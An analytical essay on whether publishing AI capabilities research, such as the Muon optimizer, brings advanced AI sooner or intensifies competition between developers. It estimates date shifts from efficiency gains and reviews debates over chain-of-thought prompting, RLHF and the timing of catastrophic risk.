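# Does publishing AI capabilities research cause a race, or only bring advanced AI sooner?

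## Two objections to publishing capabilities research

Capabilities research lets AI systems do more, or do the same things at lower cost. Companies and universities have published a great deal of it, and some people who fear what advanced AI could do think they should publish less. They tend to give two reasons, usually together: publication brings dangerous systems sooner, and it makes developers compete harder and take less care. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, and evidence that would settle one is often irrelevant to the other.

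The recent optimizer Muon makes a good test case. Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well, and an optimizer is the algorithm that works out each adjustment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that AdamW was the default optimizer for nearly a decade. In 2025 J. Liu and colleagues showed how to scale up Muon, which already existed, to large language models. They found it about twice as efficient as AdamW, a result cited in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). They also released Moonlight, a model they had trained on 5.7 trillion tokens (fragments of words), along with checkpoints saved during its training, according to *MuonAll* (2025). Two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, later used Muon for GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

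The saving varies from test to test. In *Muon* (2025), the optimizer needed 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's computation to reach a given loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a much smaller gain, 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens for the same loss. A training run is also only part of the cost of a capability, since the developer pays for data, staff and failed experiments too. This section assumes that the larger figure holds, and considers the objections to publishing a method that halves the cost of a given capability.

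Someone who objects on grounds of timing makes the *timeline argument*, a timeline being the expected date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability:

1. Once the method is public, developers need less computing power for any given capability, so somebody reaches a dangerous level earlier.
2. Without the publication, nobody would have found and spread the same result soon enough to produce the same date.
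3. An earlier date leaves less time to learn how to make such systems safe, and to prepare laws and institutions for them, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

Someone who objects on grounds of competition makes the *race argument*:

1. Once the method is public, developers who were behind catch up with the leader, or the leader expects them to.
2. A developer with a rival close behind puts less into safety than it would with room to spare.
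3. Systems built with less care are more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Some writers make only one of these objections. The post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes only the timeline argument, which holds even if no rival changes its conduct. It argues that people should have to meet a high standard of proof when they defend capabilities work by saying that it will happen soon anyway, or that it prevents a nasty surprise later by using up an "overhang" (capability that existing models or hardware would allow but that nobody has yet drawn out). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race that could happen without AI arriving any sooner. One company trims its safety testing to deploy faster, the others feel pressure to match it, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would like while keeping much the same positions relative to one another.

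### What the terms cover

*Publication* means making a method, a result, code or model weights available outside the organisation that produced them. Liu and colleagues published a method, a result and a model. A company that launches a product but keeps the method secret has made a *release* instead. Either argument can apply to a release, but rivals learn less from it because they see what is possible and must still work out how to do it.

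Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew a similar line. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defines capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, including research that makes large language models more efficient, so Muon would qualify. The company wrote that it generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities, which is an objection about timelines. It treated demonstrations of a model as a separate matter that also required care. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research rather than offer it to the public, and began deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

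In the race argument, a *lead* is the distance, in capability or in months, between the most advanced developer and the next. *Safety investment* is the staff, computing power (compute) and testing time a developer devotes to making its systems safe, plus any loss of performance it accepts for that purpose. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the trade-off for compute. A developer can use it to build stronger models, do safety research or serve customers, and compute used for one is unavailable for the others.

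*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) turns that division into a mathematical model in which the completion date and the share of compute that goes to safety are separate quantities. It helps to separate them because, as a rough calculation shows, an earlier date and a smaller share can reduce total safety compute by nearly the same amount. Suppose a developer's compute doubles every six months, as in the paper's scenario, and 5 per cent of it always goes to safety. The total compute used by month T is then proportional to 2^(T/6) − 1, which is 15 units after 24 months and 7 units after 18. If a publication brings the dangerous level of capability forward from month 24 to month 18, the safety compute used by that date drops by 53 per cent, even though the safety share hasn't changed. If the date stays at month 24 but a nervous developer cuts the safety share to 2.5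 per cent, the total drops by 50 per cent.

Among other things, the sum leaves out that a method that halves training costs also makes many safety experiments cheaper, and that compute is only one part of safety investment. Date and share are also not fully independent. In the worked example of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, halving capability research delays completion by 4.1 months, so a developer that moves compute from safety to capability should expect to finish somewhat sooner. A race can therefore shorten timelines, but it could also slow everyone down, because competing firms split the available money and talent.

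### Where the distinction comes from

When the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly. By openness he mostly meant promptly putting source code into the public domain and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He described three ways openness could affect the long run. It might speed up AI development, make the race to develop AI closer, and draw in outsiders, who could see safety problems that insiders talk themselves out of seeing.

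Bostrom thought the effect on speed was a relatively weak consideration, because he expected a marginal increase in openness to have at most a modest effect on the pace of progress. He worried much more that openness would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in compute and data, so more of them end up near the front and the leader has less freedom to slow down.

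That ranking may be out of date. Bostrom was writing when researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, so one more paper added little to what was already public. When leading developers keep their best methods private, as Anthropic said it generally did, outsiders could plausibly learn more from a single publication, which would then do more to bring advanced AI sooner as well as to shrink the leader's advantage. Bostrom also saw an often forgotten limit to the race argument. If the most dangerous systems are still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today may have spread everywhere anyway by the time developers are close to building them. In that case, publishing it now does not make the competition any tighter at that stage.

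Seven years later, the question came up again after Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. People concerned with AI safety argued about whether the release was "bad for race dynamics". In *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Riggs (2024) proposed dropping the phrase and identified two things it could mean. A rival such as OpenAI might do less testing before deploying its next model, including less red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Or it might move resources from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, to capabilities research.

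He then asked what OpenAI would cut to release its next model three months early. It could hardly cut training, because the new model must beat Claude 3, so the time would have to come from testing and product development. He doubted that a company could efficiently turn alignment researchers into capabilities researchers, since their skills and motives differ, but it could give future chips and hires to capabilities instead. He concluded that Claude 3's release probably wouldn't make OpenAI ship any sooner, though OpenAI might invest less in alignment than it would with a larger lead.

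In an appendix to the post, Riggs wrote that leaks of capabilities research "don't really 'increase race dynamics'". He argued that if a laboratory publishes a big improvement in a training technique, it does not follow that OpenAI will skimp on testing or alignment. One could call the publication harmful for other reasons, but that would be a different argument. He also listed ways ideas get out without a published paper: outsiders can infer some details of a model by querying it, employees talk or change jobs, and rivals learn from a successful product which lines of research are not dead ends. For example, after OpenAI showed that a GPT model could insert text into the middle of a passage, an outsider guessed that the company had rearranged its training documents so that the middle came last. For Claude 3, Riggs guessed, without any calculation, that all such leaks shortened timelines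 by three months at worst.

A commenter wondered whether anyone really claimed that leaks increase racing. The commenter wrote that it seemed more reasonable to object that leaks bring advanced AI sooner, and that going straight from a leak to race dynamics "is skipping at least one step".

The comment is more careful than the post. Riggs treated leaks as irrelevant to a race argument, yet he had also said that OpenAI might put more into alignment if its lead were larger. A leaked method that lets others catch up makes the lead smaller. Publication could therefore lead to racing in four steps: rivals adopt the method, the gap closes, the leader notices, and the leader responds by cutting safety work. Each step could fail, so anyone who makes the race argument about a paper needs evidence for all four, whereas the timeline argument doesn't depend on the last two.

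### Accounts that run the two together

Most discussion doesn't separate the two objections this clearly. The best-known official example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the GPT-4 model in March 2023. In a short section on "acceleration risk", OpenAI used the term for racing dynamics that lead to a decline in safety standards, for the spread of bad norms and for "accelerated AI timelines". OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether faster timelines are a separate danger or another result of racing.

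To measure this risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the launch date, the publicity strategy, or the way the model was sold would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3. But the card reports only a single result for acceleration, so a reader cannot tell whether the forecasters expected a delay to keep rivals' safety standards up, push back the date of more advanced systems, or both. The forecasts also concerned a product release, so they are poor evidence about what happens when a laboratory publishes a method.

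The same habit appears in informal discussion. In a forum thread, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one participant recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities, but not at the very front, to avoid "accelerating race-dynamics". The participant then complained that a local race between OpenAI and Anthropic was speeding up AI hype and progress. In this complaint, racing is the cause and speed is the harm. That position is coherent, but it leaves out the loss of care that makes the race argument persuasive.

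*Against racing to AGI* (2025) does better by naming both harms, but it blames the race to artificial general intelligence for each. If capabilities advance twice as fast, AI systems at any given level can assist safety research for only half as long before stronger ones replace them. Fierce competition also draws people and machines away from safety work. Only this second harm requires competition, because a careful developer with no rivals would cause the first by moving just as fast.

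In another forum discussion, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a contributor asked whether racing makes timelines "worse" as opposed to "shorter". The contributor thought that Anthropic's work no longer brought advanced AI forward by much, because so many other companies were already pushing ahead. But its presence might still press OpenAI to release products less carefully, and might persuade more companies and governments to race, and to do it with more hostility. This is one person's judgement about one company, with no data behind it, but it shows that someone can largely give up the timeline argument and still fully hold the race argument.

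Which objection applies depends on whether a publication changes how developers behave or only makes the same events happen earlier. The known facts about Muon don't settle whether it did either. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek adopted the optimizer, which presumably saved them compute. Whether their models arrived sooner as a result depends on how long someone else would have taken to show the same thing. Measurements of the optimizer also can't show whether any developer tested its next model less because it saw its rivals' costs fall.

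## How far a publication moves the date

A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model probably brings later milestones forward by two to four months, if nobody else would have found it. That estimate comes from comparing the gain with the pace at which AI is improving anyway. Researchers measure both in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data. A developer that doubles its efficiency on the same chips has doubled its effective compute.

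Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and some milestone needs L times today's amount. Developers reach it after ln(L)/ln(G) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Now somebody publishes a method that multiplies everyone's efficiency by g, once. Developers have only a factor of L/g left to gain, so they get there after (ln(L) − ln(g))/ln(G) years. The publication has moved the date by

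ln(g)/ln(G) years.

The shift does not depend on L, so near and distant milestones all move by the same amount. It equals the time the field would have needed to gain a factor of g at its normal pace.

If Muon doubles efficiency, as claimed, then g = 2. If developers use 5 times as much training compute every year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, then G = 5 × 3 = 15 and the shift is ln 2/ln 15 years, or about 3.1 months. If efficiency improves sixfold each year instead, G is 30 and the shift is about 2.4 months. A lower measurement of Muon's gain, 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens, gives a shift of only two to three weeks at G = 15.

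Even these figures are probably too high, because the formula treats every leading developer as adopting the method on the day it appears. Some will be halfway through a training run, and others will find that the gain shrinks in their largest models.

### The pace of progress

Growth in compute is the better measured part of G. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives a factor of about 5.

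The efficiency part is much harder to estimate, because developers often don't disclose how much compute a model took. The usual figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which is based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the 2024 result as the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year.

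Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher central estimate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. They took 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a statistical model that gives each AI model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. To work out how much of the rise in capability came from compute alone, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ in compute. They credited the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. The result depends heavily on which family is used. LLaMA 2 implies a factor of 4 and LLaMA 3.1 a factor of 20, and the whole range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

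The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on AI risk. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the author took the models that had reached it with record low training compute and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. The average, weighted by the author's judgement of which levels to trust, is a factor of about 60. For the following year, the author forecast a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

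MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly it gets cheaper to match a level that some model has already reached. A small model can often match such a level through *distillation*, which means training on a larger model's outputs. Distillation doesn't help anybody reach a new level first, so MIRI's figures probably overstate G for the timeline argument. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, thought the figures were too high even for catch-up progress, though he agreed that 3 was too low.

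Experiments suggest slower progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and found that most of the innovations saved little compute. They also compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network that it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. When they extended that trend to the training budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. This is a bold extrapolation, because their LSTM runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the trend has to reach. Gundlach's later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at only 1.6 times a year when model size and data stay fixed.

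In February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 paper and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and he warned that this guess might change for trivial reasons.

The table below shows what each estimate implies for a method that doubles efficiency, assuming compute grows fivefold. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are confidence intervals and others are personal judgements.

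| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Shift from a doubling, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | none given | 3.5 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 3.1 (4.1 to 1.4) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.4 (5.2 to 1.5) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.1 (3.6 to 1.5) |
| MIRI (forecast) | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.8 (3.6 to 1.2) |

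The highest central estimate of G is almost ten times the lowest, but using it instead only halves the shift, because the formula takes the logarithm of G. So the dispute over growth rates matters less here than for most forecasts. Unexpectedly, the faster AI is improving, the less any single publication moves the date, since the field would have made the same gain sooner without it.

Later papers haven't narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives 3 to 60 times a year. The October paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes a figure of 3.22 (90 per cent interval 1.54 to 6.75), which researchers inferred from the falling price of running open-weights models after allowing for cheaper hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) multiplies its estimates for hardware, spending and algorithms to get about 10 for G as a whole, which would make the shift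 3.6 months.

### Methods whose benefit grows with scale

The formula treats g as a fixed number, which seems reasonable for an optimizer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of Adam, AdamW's predecessor, over an older optimizer stayed about the same as they scaled their models up. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew, from 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. They extrapolated that an early transformer would have been 352 times as efficient at 2023 budgets.

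A publication like that raises the growth rate, so distant milestones move further than near ones. Developers who kept the LSTM would have needed a little over four years to make up a factor of 352 with extra chips alone, at the paper's compute growth rate of 4.1 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives an older, much smaller estimate of the transformer's gain, a factor of seven, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress. But compute was growing too, and when compute and algorithms together improve 15-fold a year (G = 15), the field gains a factor of seven in under nine months.

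Hardly any publications move the date far. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data produced 88 per cent of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Such a method can look unremarkable in small experiments, which makes it hard to decide whether to publish it.

### If someone else would have found it

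If a method had not been published, somebody else would usually have found it, say k months later. The calculation so far assumes that it would have stayed unknown forever.

Suppose Muon's shift is 3.1 months and another laboratory would have published the same optimizer six months later. A milestone that developers would have reached in month 5 now arrives around month 2, but one they would have reached in month 12 still arrives in month 12, because by then they would have had the same method and chips either way. The paper can't bring any milestone forward by more than the second laboratory's delay, so if that laboratory was only two weeks behind, the gain is at most two weeks.

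The doubling itself may therefore not matter for dangerous systems that are still years away. The early start matters only if it has effects that last after the others have caught up, which could happen in a few ways.

One is follow-up work, since researchers who get a method six months early can spend those months improving it. Suppose work on optimizers raises efficiency by 10 per cent a year, and the publication permanently puts that whole line of research six months ahead. Developers are then about 5 per cent more efficient at every later date than they would have been. At G = 15, that brings the date forward by about a week.

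The money and people a publication attracts can also remain after another laboratory rediscovers its result. A data centre built because of the publication is still there, and a student who switched to AI usually stays. But the field is also growing very fast for other reasons, so one paper's contribution has to be large to stand out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites headcount growth at AI laboratories of roughly 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT.

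In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published in February 2023, the company Conjecture argued that k could be longer than people assume. It reasoned that few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and that before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so a method that seemed obvious to one group might not have occurred to any other. Conjecture added that if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution because someone else would soon make it, the contributions would add up.

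Separate gains add up, within limits. Ten gains of 10 per cent multiply to a factor of 2.6, which moves the date by about four months at G = 15. In practice gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues got a factor of 7.9 when they combined innovations they had tested one by one, although multiplying the separate results had predicted 21.7. Conjecture's point about a thin field was also stronger in early 2023 than it is now, after several years of hiring and investment.

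### Whether small early gains grow

Conjecture also argued that a slight increase in progress now could bring catastrophe significantly earlier. If this is right, rediscovery is less reassuring. The post includes a graph of AI capabilities rising exponentially towards the first lethal system. A second curve gets a small boost early on and reaches the lethal level much sooner.

Shah objected in the comments that the boost in the graph wasn't small, because it was equivalent to a third or a half of all the time remaining before catastrophe. One publication would have to achieve as much as the entire field does in a third of that time. He suggested that an effect on that scale would require a method that delivers GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's compute. He also pointed out that if somebody advances an exponential trend to where it would have been a year from now, every later milestone comes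 exactly one year sooner, however far away it is.

The gap that matters for a timeline is the horizontal one. With G = 15, developers with an early doubling have 6,750 times today's effective compute after three years, and developers without it reach that level 3.1 months later. The graph is still persuasive because the vertical gap grows so much. Developers without the doubling have 3,375 times today's effective compute after three years, so a gap that started out equal to today's effective compute has grown 3,375-fold.

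Another commenter accepted this for exponential growth but thought Conjecture's conclusion might hold if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. This could happen if AI systems took over AI research and each generation sped up work on the next. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that estimates differ on whether such a feedback loop would sustain itself.

The argument still fails if growth is hyperbolic, at least in the simplest case. Suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to effective compute, starting from the pace that corresponds to G = 15. Without the publication, the field then reaches its next doubling in about 2.2 months, compared with 3.1 months under steady exponential growth. A publication that supplies that doubling today therefore saves only 2.2 months. More generally, whenever the pace of progress depends only on how far the field has got, a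 head start stays the same length from then on.

The head start can get shorter or longer if progress also depends on other things. The years it takes to build chip factories, whatever anyone publishes, tend to shorten it. So does clawback, the slowdown after developers have used up the easy gains. New investment can lengthen it. Conjecture would have had a better case if it had argued from investment instead of exponential growth.

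### The dispute over chain-of-thought prompting

Since nobody can observe how long rediscovery would have taken, people argue from examples. Conjecture used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. According to its post, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run on a language model, knew the technique for a few years before most researchers did. When it became public, laboratories began training models to reason this way, and the models improved considerably. Conjecture took this as proof that obscurity had "drastically slowed down progress".

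Shah asked what justified "drastically". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose work the post criticised, disagreed with almost every step of the story. He thought the trick caught on around the time of Google's large model PaLM because models had only just become good enough to benefit from it. He doubted that the researchers working on mathematics had picked it up from a game, because anyone would try asking a model to show its working on a maths problem, and laboratories had discussed the idea internally many times. He estimated that the delay had almost no effect on timelines.

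Christiano also asked what large improvement had come from training models on chains of thought, noting that ChatGPT did not use it. That objection is much weaker now, because developers have since built reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's newsletter lists an estimate that the early ones brought roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on some science and maths benchmarks. At G = 15, a tenfold gain is about ten months of progress.

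His main point has held up better. Ho suggests in the same newsletter that training for reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of it. If so, a paper describing the technique several years earlier would have gone unused until models were large enough, and would hardly have moved the date.

### The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

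Christiano had a personal stake in the other case. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. He worked on it for safety reasons, but it also makes models more useful. In a passage that Conjecture quotes, he wrote that imitation learning, where a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. He thought that as RLHF became more important, it also became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it".

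In early 2023 a commenter challenged him with the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched a few months earlier. The commenter believed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect like investing another $10 billion in capabilities research. The commenter also argued that other laboratories had not been about to do the same, since only Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, had set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half after GPT-3.

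Christiano replied that OpenAI would have succeeded about as well by training on examples of good dialogue. He thought ChatGPT impressed people so much because they had underestimated language models, and he expected them to notice their mistake by the launch of GPT-4 at the latest. He wanted to know how much investment had moved forward in time, and by how long.

The commenter guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that such an increase would shorten timelines by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks. The commenter's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because this money would go more directly into building advanced AI than most investment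 does.

The date-shift formula gives a rough check. If 2 to 5 per cent more money buys 2 to 5 per cent more effective compute from then on, the shift at G = 15 is three to seven days, a little below Christiano's range. A shift of 8 weeks would require a lasting increase in effective compute of about 50 per cent, so the commenter's figure holds only if ChatGPT drew in far more money later, or if that money was far more productive than average.

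Christiano and the commenter never settled whether RLHF had been necessary. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to insult its users that February, the commenter took it as evidence for RLHF, since Microsoft had reportedly trained the chatbot without it. Christiano blamed poor training, and noted that the chatbot repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not. The case is also an imperfect guide to the effects of publication, because OpenAI had released a product, and much of the disputed effect came from investors and rivals seeing how popular it was. The commenter also made a race argument, worrying that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing laboratories.

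### How much progress comes from published work

No one seems to have directly measured how much of the improvement in efficiency comes from published work. The closest study is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It used a regression to separate gains shared by all developers from gains specific to one company. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024. The company effects were also large. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much.

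Shared progress can come from publication, but also from an engineer changing jobs or from developers each working out the same method. And if only one company adopts a published method, the regression counts the benefit as that company's own rather than as shared progress.

Mertens and colleagues also found that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, which suggests that published methods do more to make an existing level of capability cheaper than to bring forward a new one. That figure may be too high because their leading model for the first period is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the more capable GPT-4. Starting from a smaller model exaggerates the growth in frontier compute.

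Publications may account for a smaller share of progress than the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests, because researchers can only test methods they know about. One could conclude from that work that nearly all progress comes from publications, since Google published the transformer in 2017 and its sister company DeepMind published the better rule for dividing compute in 2022. But the reconstruction falls short of the older estimate of total progress, 22,000 times, by a factor of 6.5. Unpublished techniques could explain part of the difference, and so could better data, which Ho believes is behind most recent gains. According to his newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Developers would keep buying data even if nobody published another method.

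The missing number matters little for a single paper but a great deal for a general policy of not publishing. At G = 15, the field gains a factor of 15 in 12 months. If the entire threefold yearly gain in efficiency came from publications, and nobody would have rediscovered any of it, the same progress without them would take about 20 months. If publications supplied half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, it would take about 15 months. Rediscovery would bring both figures closer to 12 months.

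## Whether an earlier date is harmful in itself

If a publication brings dangerous AI forward by some weeks or months, and every developer behaves as it would have anyway, only sooner, it isn't obvious that a catastrophe becomes more likely. If capabilities, safety research and regulation all moved forward by a year, developers would build the first dangerous system in, say, 2029 instead of 2030. But safety researchers would already know what they would otherwise have known in 2030, and legislators would already have passed the same laws, so people would be just as well prepared for the danger.

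Some preparation for advanced AI depends on calendar time rather than on how advanced AI is, so an earlier date cuts it short. A doctoral student needs about the same number of years to train however good the models are, and a new regulator needs time to hire people and learn the job. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complains that politics is slow and compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to set their own standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass. The timeline argument holds only if this slow preparation matters a good deal.

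Much preparation begins in response to AI progress but isn't sped up by it. For example, legislators may take up a bill because AI has alarmed them, and still need just as long to pass it. Suppose AI alarms them in month 12, the bill takes 24 months, and the first dangerous system appears in month 36, just as the law takes effect. A publication today that brings both the alarm and the dangerous system forward by six months does no harm here, since legislators start in month 6 and finish in month 30, when the dangerous system now arrives. But if the publication comes after they have started, it brings forward only the dangerous system, and for six months there is no law. The same goes for a safety project that can't begin until a certain model exists. A late publication can therefore take away more preparation time than an early one that moves the date by the same amount.

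### Bostrom's reasons for and against

In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom suggested that safety research might fall behind as the field becomes more open, because safety researchers already tend to share their results and so gain less from the change than capabilities researchers do. He also thought that people would get better at preparing over time, through improved institutions, research methods and international coordination, and that faster AI progress would leave less time for this. He was less sure how an earlier date would affect the politics of advanced AI, because that depends on how the world changes over the coming decades.

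His point about safety research concerns a general move towards openness, so it doesn't fully apply to a single paper. Safety researchers can use a cheaper training method too. His point about institutions applies more readily, because a better optimizer doesn't help parliaments pass laws.

An earlier date might also save lives. Bostrom noted that almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might greatly reduce the death rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) puts the toll at 170,000 people a day. If a doubling in efficiency brings that AI forward by 3.1 months, about 16 million fewer people die before it arrives. This is the most lives the earlier date could save, because it assumes that all deaths stop on the day the AI arrives. Among roughly 8 billion people, an extra 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk would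 add the same number of expected deaths. Nobody can estimate a publication's effect on extinction risk that precisely, so even someone who cares only about people now alive can't be confident whether the earlier date is good or bad.

But for someone who gives future generations equal weight, getting the benefits three months sooner matters very little compared with any change in the chance that humanity survives. Even on this view, there could be a reason to hurry. Bostrom pointed out that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) might protect humanity from nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats to human survival, and the sooner it came, the less time humanity would be exposed to them.

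### Risks that build up and risks taken once

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because it has another year to do so. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and people take it once, however long they waited beforehand. The philosopher Toby Ord calls a step risk a transition risk, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

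An earlier date reduces the state risks of the world before advanced AI by shortening the time people spend in it. It doesn't directly change the step risk. If the transition to advanced AI had a fixed 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, it would be just as dangerous in 2029 as in 2030. The timeline argument works only if preparation lowers the step risk by more than waiting adds in state risks.

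How fast is fast enough can be worked out. Let h be the yearly chance of catastrophe from everything other than AI, and p(T) the chance that the transition goes wrong if it happens in year T. The chance of surviving both is

e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T)).

Delaying the transition to advanced AI carries a state risk, the chance each year of a catastrophe before the transition happens. Waiting still improves the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as long as the chance of a safe transition grows by a larger percentage each year than the annual state risk. Bostrom's 2026 paper attributes this condition to a model that Binder published in 2021. As an invented example, suppose the step risk, the chance that the transition itself goes wrong, is 10 per cent and falls by one percentage point a year, while the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year. Bringing the transition forward by three months then adds about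 0.25 percentage points of step risk and removes about 0.025 points of state risk. The earlier date would be safer only if a year of preparation lowered the step risk by less than about 0.1 points.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the state risks before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, which is a big reason he thought faster progress in computer hardware was undesirable. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary written for an online reading group, includes a challenge from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, which is whatever prevents almost all planets from producing a civilisation visible from afar. If the filter lies in humanity's future, AI is a poor candidate, because an AI that killed its makers could still spread through space and be visible. Some other danger would then be greater than it seems. But the filter may just as well lie in the past, perhaps at the origin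 of life, so this is weak evidence for high state risks.

AI also creates state risks. Bostrom warns in a 2026 paper that systems somewhat short of full artificial general intelligence (AGI) could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war, and that this danger lasts until something reduces it. A publication that brings every level of capability forward by three months doesn't get the world through this period more quickly, because the period both starts and ends three months earlier. People lose three months of the safer time before it.

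### If everything moves forward together

Even if all preparation kept pace, one harm would remain. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord asked what would happen if science, technology, the economy and moral norms all moved forward by a year. Ord concluded that whether this would be good depends on what eventually brings humanity to an end, even though life has generally been getting better and one would therefore expect people to be better off from then on.

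Suppose humanity has five years left, and the quality of life in those years is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 15. If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, moving progress forward by a year gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a total of 20. But if an invention will end humanity, and progress brings that invention forward by a year too, people get 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 14, because they skip the first year and gain no extra year at the end.

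If AI is going to kill everyone when it reaches a certain level of capability, a publication that brings that date forward by 3.1 months shortens everyone's life by 3.1 months. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 10 per cent, the expected loss is about nine days per person, and there is a 90 per cent chance of getting the benefits of AI three months sooner. Few people would oppose publication over nine days. The timeline argument is much stronger when it rests on lost preparation, because having less time to prepare can raise the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent.

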